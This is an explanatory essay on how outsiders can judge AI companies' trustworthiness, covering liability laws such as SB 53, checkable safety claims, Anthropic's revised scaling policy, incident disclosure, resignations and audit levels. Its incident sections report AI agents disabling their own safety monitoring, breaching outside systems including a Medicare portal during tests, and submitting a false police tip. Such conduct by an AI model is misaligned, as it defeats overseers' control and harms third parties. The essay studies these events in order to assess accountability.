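Legal liability can make a company's statements stronger evidence of its trustworthiness, because a false statement then exposes the company to a penalty that a true one doesn't. In the invented example of 200 companies, suppose the safety report includes a specific claim that the company has tested for a certain danger. Suppose also that 95 per cent of trustworthy companies and 80 per cent of untrustworthy ones would make this claim on a blog. If the threat of a penalty deterred half of the untrustworthy companies that would otherwise make the claim, only 40 per cent of untrustworthy companies would make it. The likelihood ratio would double to about 2.4, and the claim would raise the probability that a company is trustworthy from 0.50 to 0.70 instead of 0.54.

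A blog post usually carries the least legal risk, but it still carries some. American regulators can act against deceptive advertising, and investors can sue over knowingly or recklessly false statements that affect the share price, whether the company made them in a blog post or anywhere else. Vague statements are much safer for the company because a phrase like "committed to safety" is hard to prove false.

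Liability is stricter for the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the American public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company over an important false statement or omission without proving that it meant to deceive them. Its directors can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. This makes specific facts in a registration statement more credible than the same facts on a blog. But the law protects investors, so a company has to disclose what would matter to them, which might not include a danger to the public that is unlikely to affect profits. Companies also have an incentive to list every risk their lawyers can think of, because a clear warning weakens an investor's case. A general warning in such a list is therefore poor evidence of candour.

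California has a law written specifically for claims about AI danger. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text of the law as enacted in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes the most duties on "large" developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

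- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of those risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, while incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury must go to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

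The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, whether in the required reports or elsewhere, such as in a blog post or an interview. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A false claim about the privacy of users' conversations would therefore usually fall outside the ban.

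A large developer faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Being caught lying would probably hurt a large company far more than the fine. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception seems fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but it means that the threat of a fine is better reason to trust a company's honesty than its competence.

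A penalty for lying works only if someone is likely to discover the lie. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect employees who work on these risks if they report violations, and it requires companies to keep unredacted copies of their reports for five years, which would help an investigator who already had reason to look. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) raises a similar problem with rules about training data, because existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures.

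In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account. They say the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. They regard this as a first step that will produce evidence for better laws. They also say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the companies' reports, so readers have reason to consider whose interests its recommendations serve.

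Gaps in the law's definitions also limit what outsiders can infer when a company reports nothing. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the Hugging Face hack below the threshold. A company could therefore have a serious incident, report nothing and still comply with the law.

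Liability might also make companies say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* worried that the ban on misleading statements would give companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. The required reports limit how far a large developer can avoid the subject, but its staff could still become more guarded in interviews. If every company covered by the law publishes the required report, publication has a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers can learn something only from the contents.

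New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in the US Congress, all of which would create a federal regulator to evaluate advanced models. If one passed and the regulator repeated some of the companies' tests, publishing a false result would be much riskier for a company.

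### Admissions of failure and warnings of danger

People usually find a statement more believable when it harms the speaker. Courts accept some second-hand evidence on similar grounds, since a person would hardly have said something so damaging unless it was true. But when a company admits a failure, the admission can be good evidence both that the company is honest and that it has poor control over its models.

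More invented figures can separate the two. Suppose a company with good control has a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, and one with poor control has a 60 per cent chance. An honest company reports 90 per cent of its failures and a dishonest one reports 10 per cent. Before hearing anything, an outsider gives the company an even chance of being honest and, separately, an even chance of having good control. The table shows how likely each kind of company is to admit a failure.

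| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Good control | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Poor control | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The four numbers add up to 0.80. Honest companies account for 0.72 of that total, and companies with good control account for 0.20. An admission should therefore raise the probability that the company is honest from 0.50 to 0.90 and lower the probability that it has good control from 0.50 to 0.25. If the year passes without an admission, the probability of honesty falls to 0.40 and the probability of good control rises to 0.56. An outsider who hears an admission should therefore trust the company more to report its risks, but less to prevent them.

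Admitting a failure is also weaker evidence of honesty if a journalist was about to publish the story anyway, because a dishonest company would then have nearly as much reason to admit it as an honest one. Suppose 90 per cent of honest companies and 80 per cent of dishonest ones would admit the failure in that situation. The admission then raises the probability of honesty only to about 0.53.

A warning about what a model can do is harder to interpret than an admission of failure, because it may not harm the company. The advice to Anthropic's head that stating a fear about yourself is worse than silence depends on the assumption that such warnings reduce trust in a company. But a warning that a model can break into most computer systems is also evidence to investors and customers that the model is very capable, and it may persuade legislators to impose rules that smaller rivals can't afford.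 The likelihood ratio for honesty could then be close to 1, because honest and dishonest companies would both have reasons to give the warning.

A warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Readers can probably judge it best by looking for details that an advertisement would leave out. "Our model is astonishingly good at finding security flaws" flatters the company, unlike "Our monitoring missed this behaviour for two months" or a statement that the model is too unreliable for work that customers want to buy. It also helps to check whether the company acts on the warning at its own expense, for example by restricting access to a product it could have sold.

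### How many claims outsiders can check

A company's specific, factual claims are useful to outsiders mainly if somebody can check them. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers to see whether outsiders could validate them using only the information released alongside them. He scored each claim on a six-field reproducibility rubric. Only 21 per cent, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

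The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what outsiders would need to repeat the evaluation. For example, a claim that a model "resists misuse" would be ambiguous because a reader can't tell which kinds of misuse it covers or how much resistance is enough. A claim that a model scored 85 per cent on a chemistry test would be incomplete if the company didn't say how many attempts the model had at each question. Even with a complete description, outsiders could not repeat the test if the questions were secret.

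Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few to give a precise figure for the industry. A larger study by Mahule also found that many claims lacked good support. *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from 68 model cards, which are short documents describing a model, and 24 reports from a public benchmarking project. Of all the claims, 38.1 per cent were well supported and 20.1 per cent were unsubstantiated. Of the safety claims, 26.3 per cent were well supported and 28.1 per cent were unsubstantiated. The two studies used different documents and standards, so the difference between 21 and 38 per cent doesn't show that either is wrong.

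Even accurate test results may not support the conclusion a company draws from them. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, argued that when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, they often failed to show that their tests supported this.

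For example, OpenAI said that its o3 model was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but couldn't yet do so. It published results from four biology tests. The model did well on one and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest that the model *was* dangerous, and OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic said that one of its models was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests it had based that conclusion on. Stein-Perlman was less critical of DeepMind's results on hacking, which were low enough to suggest that its models weren't dangerous, though the company hadn't said what score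 would have changed its mind.

That omission matters a lot under the causal definition of warranted trust. If a company would have declared its model safe whatever the tests showed, the declaration has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence that the model is safe. A company that commits beforehand to a score at which it would call the model dangerous lets outsiders see that its conclusion depended on the result.

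Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated what their models could do because of poor *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a test because it lacks a tool or puts its answer in the wrong format, and users could later fix such problems. One model scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but had scored 0.51 when METR, an outside evaluator, tested it. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were striking, and said that public information didn't allow a systematic analysis.

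Anthropic had already noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed weaker elicitation explained the difference, but allowed that there might be a good reason for it and said the company should explain. One commenter defended high thresholds, arguing that the tests leave out things needed for real work, such as long-term memory, so a high score may exaggerate the danger. This is a reasonable defence of a high threshold, but it doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The models in the dispute are now well out of date, but a company could make the same mistakes with any model.

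A company's claim can be true even when its evidence doesn't support it, as one of Stein-Perlman's examples shows. Meta had concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and on one set its score rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman nevertheless accepted that Meta was right and the model wasn't dangerous, even though Meta's tests had given nobody a good reason to believe it.

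Similarly, Chaudhury's audit does not show that 79 per cent of the claims were false. If trustworthy and untrustworthy companies are equally likely to make a claim that nobody can check, the claim should not change an outsider's estimate of the company. The outsider can then ask why nobody can check it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don’t Trust the Process* that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify restricting access, and that limited access also makes it easier to misrepresent a system. A trustworthy company might well keep its questions about pathogens secret to protect the public.

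It is harder to think of a good reason for not saying how many attempts a model had at each question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70 per cent of trustworthy companies and 40 per cent of untrustworthy ones would publish that number. Leaving it out would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.60, or 0.5, and would lower the probability that the company is trustworthy from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. The reported score might still be accurate.

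## Comparing a company's conduct with its promises

Outsiders can rarely check a promise when a company makes it. After its deadline has passed, they can sometimes find out whether the company kept it, and over several years the results form a track record.

### How to read a track record

Reading a track record takes four steps:

1. Copy the promise word for word, with the date the company made it and the date it falls due.
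2. Before looking at the outcome, decide what would show that the company had kept the promise and what would show that it hadn't.
3. Find out what happened, and note whether the account comes from the company or from someone else.
4. Record the promise as kept, broken, revised or impossible to check.

A promise counts as revised if the company changed or withdrew it before it was due, and as broken if the company missed it, even if the company rewrote it afterwards. Choosing which promises to follow before knowing how they turned out also helps, because it stops a critic or press officer from picking only the ones that support their case.

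The share of promises a company has kept can depend heavily on how the reader counts revised ones. Suppose a company made ten promises, kept six, broke one and revised three. It kept 86 per cent if the reader leaves out the revised ones, and 60 per cent if the reader counts them as failures. Neither figure is obviously right, so the reader has to look at each revision.

Anthropic is a good real example because it publishes dated safety goals, grades itself on them, and keeps the old versions in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one is less serious than breaking a contract. One goal, set on 19 February 2026 and due on 1 October, concerned its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The table compares four parts of the goal with what Anthropic reported on 19 October.

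| What Anthropic said it would do | What would show it | What Anthropic reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates | Dates of the internal and public versions | It has kept the public version up to date | Revised in July; outsiders can't check it |
| Check a representative sample of training data against the constitution | A description of the checks in its risk reports | It ran the checks, found nothing its other reviews had missed, and no longer runs them routinely | Kept at first, then dropped |
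| Use research on models' internal workings when assessing their behaviour | Findings in its system cards | All recent system cards include such evidence | Kept |
| Thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are well behaved | Published tests using deliberately misaligned models | It did this, but less extensively than it had intended | Partly broken |

Anthropic described the July revision as a clarification. The revision moved the start of the 90 days from an internal update to the deployment of a model trained on the updated constitution. If Anthropic changed the document in January and first deployed such a model in June, the deadline would move from April to September.

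Anthropic labelled the whole goal "retired", which hides both the part it kept and the part where it fell short. Its admission that it fell short is some evidence of honesty, because outsiders would have had trouble discovering how much testing it had intended. But the table relies almost entirely on Anthropic's own account, and readers can check only the published findings.

Another goal shows why it is worth copying a promise early. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of a security project by 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September, saying it wanted to use the resources for other security work. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal. Someone who read only the latest version would conclude that Anthropic had met its deadline and miss the delay of four and a half months, which a copy of the original would reveal. Anthropic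 (2026) does log such changes publicly, so a patient reader can still reconstruct what happened.

### The White House commitments

Researchers have applied a similar method to many companies at once. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated material, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems.

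*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. A company earned a point for this if its documents identified such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

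Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. It is unclear, for instance, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI did best, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had had the least time. xAI was not a signatory, so the study provides no evidence about it.

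Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results section. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7 per cent each, so the average for all 16 can't exceed 20.8 per cent.

The highest average score was 92.2 per cent, for the commitment to identify AI-generated audio and images. Many companies earned these points because they made no models that produce audio or images, so a company can score well on a commitment that requires no action from it. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 83.9 per cent, which was still higher than for any other commitment.

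A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing anything. It might also have a good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that some companies disclosed general information about their security, which suggests that others could too.

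In a hypothetical case, if 10 of the 16 companies protected their weights well but only half of those published evidence of it, 5 companies would earn the point and the score would be 31 per cent, although 63 per cent had kept the promise. The score could also be too high, because a company could publish an excellent security policy and ignore it.

The researchers also gave a company credit for helpful steps even when the company's other actions undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scores don't measure whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have advertised this without the commitments.

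The study is therefore better evidence about openness than about safety. The gap between 83 and 13 per cent probably reflects a real difference in how much the companies disclosed. But a gap of one indicator, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, means very little, because the scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the scores. The evidence is also nearly two years old.

### When a company rewrites its own safety policy

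The White House commitments stayed the same while the researchers scored them, but companies can change their own safety policies whenever they like. Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since publishing it in September 2023. The original policy consisted of if-then promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards and would pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time.

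Some early changes were minor. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Other changes affected more important promises. Anthropic had said it would define its tests for the fourth safety level before training a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company might have abandoned this promise when it released Claude 4 Opus. The article later added that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its policy page, though not on the page itself, and few readers were likely to find that document.

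In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under the third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company may have had good technical reasons, but a standard gives outsiders less assurance if the company can lower it just before having to meet it.

The biggest revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the most demanding safeguards are only recommendations. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

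- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- **Slow governments.** The company had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but they had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth.
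- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security against theft was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same argument to *TIME*.

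The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. The company says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that it might be unable to meet some later requirements alone, so it could have made the promise explicitly conditional from the beginning. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

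Karnofsky also noted that the policy had always allowed for revision and for exceptions when competitors did less. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, show that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, broadened it to cover any competitor about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So someone who relied on the 2023 text had good reason to think the promise was nearly unconditional. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely considered the promise broken.

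By the definitions above, Anthropic revised the pause commitment rather than breaking it, because it made the change before reaching the levels that would have tested it. The revision is still evidence about whether the company will keep safety promises when they cost money. Anthropic kept this one while doing so cost little, and withdrew it when it expected the cost to become very high. A company that had never meant to pause would probably have done the same, but so might a sincere one that had come to believe that pausing alone would do harm. The revision should therefore lower an outsider's estimate of how likely Anthropic is to keep costly safety promises, but it isn't conclusive.

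Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive. They noted that Anthropic had added regular risk reports and the dated goals without weakening any safeguards already in place. They also pointed out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger an expensive pause. On balance, they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep, but they thought Anthropic could have made more firm promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

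### Who decides when a promise applies

Critics also object that Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions in its policy have been met, and Williams and Freund describe the company as grading its own homework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which appoints some of its directors) decide whether the redactions are significant.

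Many employees can read the full reports and object if the public version leaves out too much. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for executives to avoid a review, though the Trust is still part of the company's governance.

A dispute about one threshold shows how much can depend on judgement. The policy requires extra measures once AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had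 already crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This counts against the critics' simplest charge, that a company will never declare its own conditions met. It made the announcement in a document for investors, where false statements carry legal risk. But Zinner notes that the company hasn't published enough of its forecasts for readers to assess the decision, so they have to take its word about when the threshold applied.

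*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, and that an independent body can make it justify its conduct and can impose consequences. Anthropic's reports and dated goals give outsiders a partial view of its conduct. But nobody outside the company can make it keep a voluntary promise it has decided to withdraw, except where a law such as SB 53 requires it to follow its published plans.

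### The charge that Anthropic is untrustworthy

In November 2025, before the largest revision, a critic published a long online argument that Anthropic was untrustworthy. The critic urged its employees to press for stronger governance and to consider stopping work on making its models more capable. The main charges were that:

- Anthropic's leaders had given at least two early investors the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did;
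- it had lobbied to weaken safety laws while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation;
- it had removed promises from its scaling policy without announcing it, including a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause;
- its board and the Trust might be too weak to resist pressure from investors and competitors.

One reader replied that "untrustworthy" was too vague, because the critic hadn't said whether Anthropic was worse than other AI companies, companies in general or some other standard. The same reader thought the critic had mixed evidence with inference and had given too little weight to the possibility that leaders change their minds for good reasons. Another reader answered that the leaders' motives didn't matter, only whether the company would keep its promises when it had incentives not to. An OpenAI employee defended both companies, arguing that it makes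 sense for leaders to change their views in a field where everyone keeps learning.

The charges aren't equally strong. The charge about removed promises is easy to check because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy. The promise to investors fails the first step of the procedure, because it came from private conversations and outsiders have no agreed wording to compare with what happened. The investors' similar recollections are some evidence that Anthropic's leaders said something reassuring, but they can't show whether it was a promise or a description of current plans.

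A verdict on whether to trust a company should specify what the company is being trusted to do. The evidence is fairly strong that people shouldn't rely on Anthropic's voluntary policies to stay the same for several years. There is much less evidence here about whether the company protects customers' data or reports its test results truthfully. People deciding whether to rely on a promise don't need to know why earlier ones changed, because frequent revisions, even sincere ones, give them less reason to plan around the next promise.

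### Incidents and how soon companies reported them

A company that notices a problem late probably has poor monitoring, which is a failure of competence. A company that notices early but tells people late may be unwilling to admit the problem or badly organised. News reports often give only the total time between the start of a problem and its disclosure, which makes these explanations hard to separate.

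According to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026), by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Most of the cases were from May or June. They are evidence of poor control, though OpenAI's decision to publish them is evidence of some honesty. The number of cases can't be used to rank OpenAI against other companies, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more.

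One of the most serious delays concerned Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September, two to four months later depending on the exact dates. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, though a breach with minor effects would probably not qualify. The delay is evidence against OpenAI's honesty with the people affected if it knew in June, or against its monitoring if it found out only in September.

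OpenAI was more forthcoming about two later cases, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. It said it had no satisfying explanation for their behaviour, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company that cared only about its image would probably have offered a reassuring explanation or said nothing.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it blamed a mistake in the test set-up but also judged that the models had behaved recklessly. The account is fairly candid, because the company could have blamed only the set-up. In October it reported other unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension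 probably made testing harder, so it is better evidence than a statement of concern that the company took the problem seriously.

Anthropic was slower to report a case from July, when one of its models submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". As with the Medicare breach, outsiders would need to know when the company discovered the incident to tell how much of the delay was due to poor monitoring.

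Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). So similar failures of control occurred at four leading developers. If Google and Meta confirmed the incidents only because reporters asked, their confirmations are weaker evidence of honesty than OpenAI's list of cases.

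Less information is available about xAI, which had disclosed nothing about its models' risks when the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored it in 2025. If xAI has published no comparable list of incidents, that is weak evidence that it has had none.

### Insiders who resign and warn

Employees can sometimes say what a company's published record leaves out, such as whether managers listened when safety staff objected to a launch. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, calling the company's culture "broken".

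These warnings combine claims about how companies behave with claims about the risk of extinction. Coxon's former job provides some grounds for judging Anthropic's conduct, but weaker grounds for judging OpenAI's. It provides no special knowledge of the future, so the warning about extinction depends on arguments that outsiders can assess for themselves. Some people who stayed at Anthropic share this worry. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, while judging current models to be low-risk. Those who leave and those who stay may therefore disagree more about how the company should respond than about how large the danger is.

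Robinson was in an unusually good position to know how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, but "broken" is too vague to check. A claim that managers had removed a particular result from a particular report would be much more useful, because an investigator could look for the earlier draft. OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, Digital Market Reports, 2026) is also too vague to check. The company could support it by naming a launch it had delayed and giving the original date and the reason for the delay.

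Employees who resign publicly are probably more worried than their colleagues and more able to give up their pay. Those who stay may be less worried, or may keep quiet because they own shares in the company or hope to change it from within. So outsiders shouldn't treat either group as speaking for the whole staff.

Several public resignations can be far stronger evidence that a company is careless than one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful company has 20 deeply worried employees, a careless one of the same size has 200, and each of these employees has a 5 per cent chance of resigning publicly in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation is 64 per cent at the careful company (1 − 0.95²⁰) and almost 100 per cent at the careless one, which is only about 1.6 times as high. The chance of five or more is less than 1 per cent at the careful company and about 97 per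 cent at the careless one.

This calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but one resignation may encourage others. In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. If many follow this advice, resignations will become more common at careful and careless companies alike, so outsiders will learn less from each one. The companies would also lose some of the people most likely to notice and report a problem.

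Anonymous accounts can include the views of employees who haven't resigned. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither company denied in its response that some employees are worried. But readers can't tell how many employees Axios meant by "many", or whether those who spoke to reporters had worked with the models.

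The silence of former employees is reassuring only if they are free to speak. Anthropic used to ask some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and at least some of these agreements also forbade employees to mention that they existed. After this became public in July 2024, the company said it was removing such terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In its scaling policy, it now promises not to use agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Outsiders can check this promise more easily than most, because a single former employee with a copy of a newer agreement could show that the company had broken it.

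## Relying on outside assessors

Former employees can settle a few narrow questions about a company, such as what their contracts forbade them to say. They can't tell the public whether this month's safety tests were thorough, and hardly anyone else outside the company can find out. The public therefore needs someone to look on its behalf, as the independent mechanic did for the driver whose garage had repaired her car. People then have *proxy evidence*, meaning they judge the company by the inspector's report rather than by their own observations.

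In her 2009 lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, O'Neill argued that complex societies can't avoid relying on outside assessors. A regular customer learns from experience whether a newsagent will have the morning paper, but few people understand a bank or a hospital well enough to judge it that way, so they use indirect signs. Someone who knows little about computers can still choose one sensibly by its specification, brand and guarantee. O'Neill thought such methods fallible but not stupid, and saw audit as a special case of them.

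### Two tests of an audit

O'Neill asked whether any given audit makes the audited organisation perform in a more trustworthy way and whether it helps non-experts decide whom to trust.

O'Neill thought many systems of accountability fail one test or both, and school league tables are her clearest example. Their simple totals, which treat all subjects alike, can mislead the parents they are meant to help. Exam targets can also make schools worse. She cited Warwick Mansell's book *Education by Numbers* on how pressure to score well had distorted the teaching the scores were supposed to measure. In an invented case, a school moves 30 pupils from physics, which half of them would pass, to an easier subject that 80 per cent would pass. The school gains nine passes and rises in the table, although its teaching has not improved.

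More detail doesn't necessarily help. Many patients sign thorough medical consent forms without understanding them. O'Neill suspected that doctors would earn more trust with a simplified but honest account, though it wouldn't meet the official standard. She also pointed out that polls had generally shown trust falling over the decades when accountability grew stricter. That is only a correlation, and she allowed that real malpractice explained part of the decline.

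In AI, some evidence suggests that outside assessment passes the first test. Anthropic found only three of its models' four break-ins into outside systems when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included the fourth break-in. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth break-in if it hadn't been preparing to share transcripts with METR. METR also lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which the companies could then fix.

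The second test is harder to pass. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own risks is 186 pages long, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Very few voters or customers will read it, and fewer could identify its weak arguments. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, reviews part of the assessment, but this is no substitute for an outside reviewer.

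### Four levels of assurance

"Independently assessed" can describe anything from a week with a public chatbot to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet the relevant standards, carried out with deep and secure access to non-public information.

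| Level | What the auditors depend on | What they can assess | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of existing practice, and the proposed baseline for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's statements | Risks across the company, more fully | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
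| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
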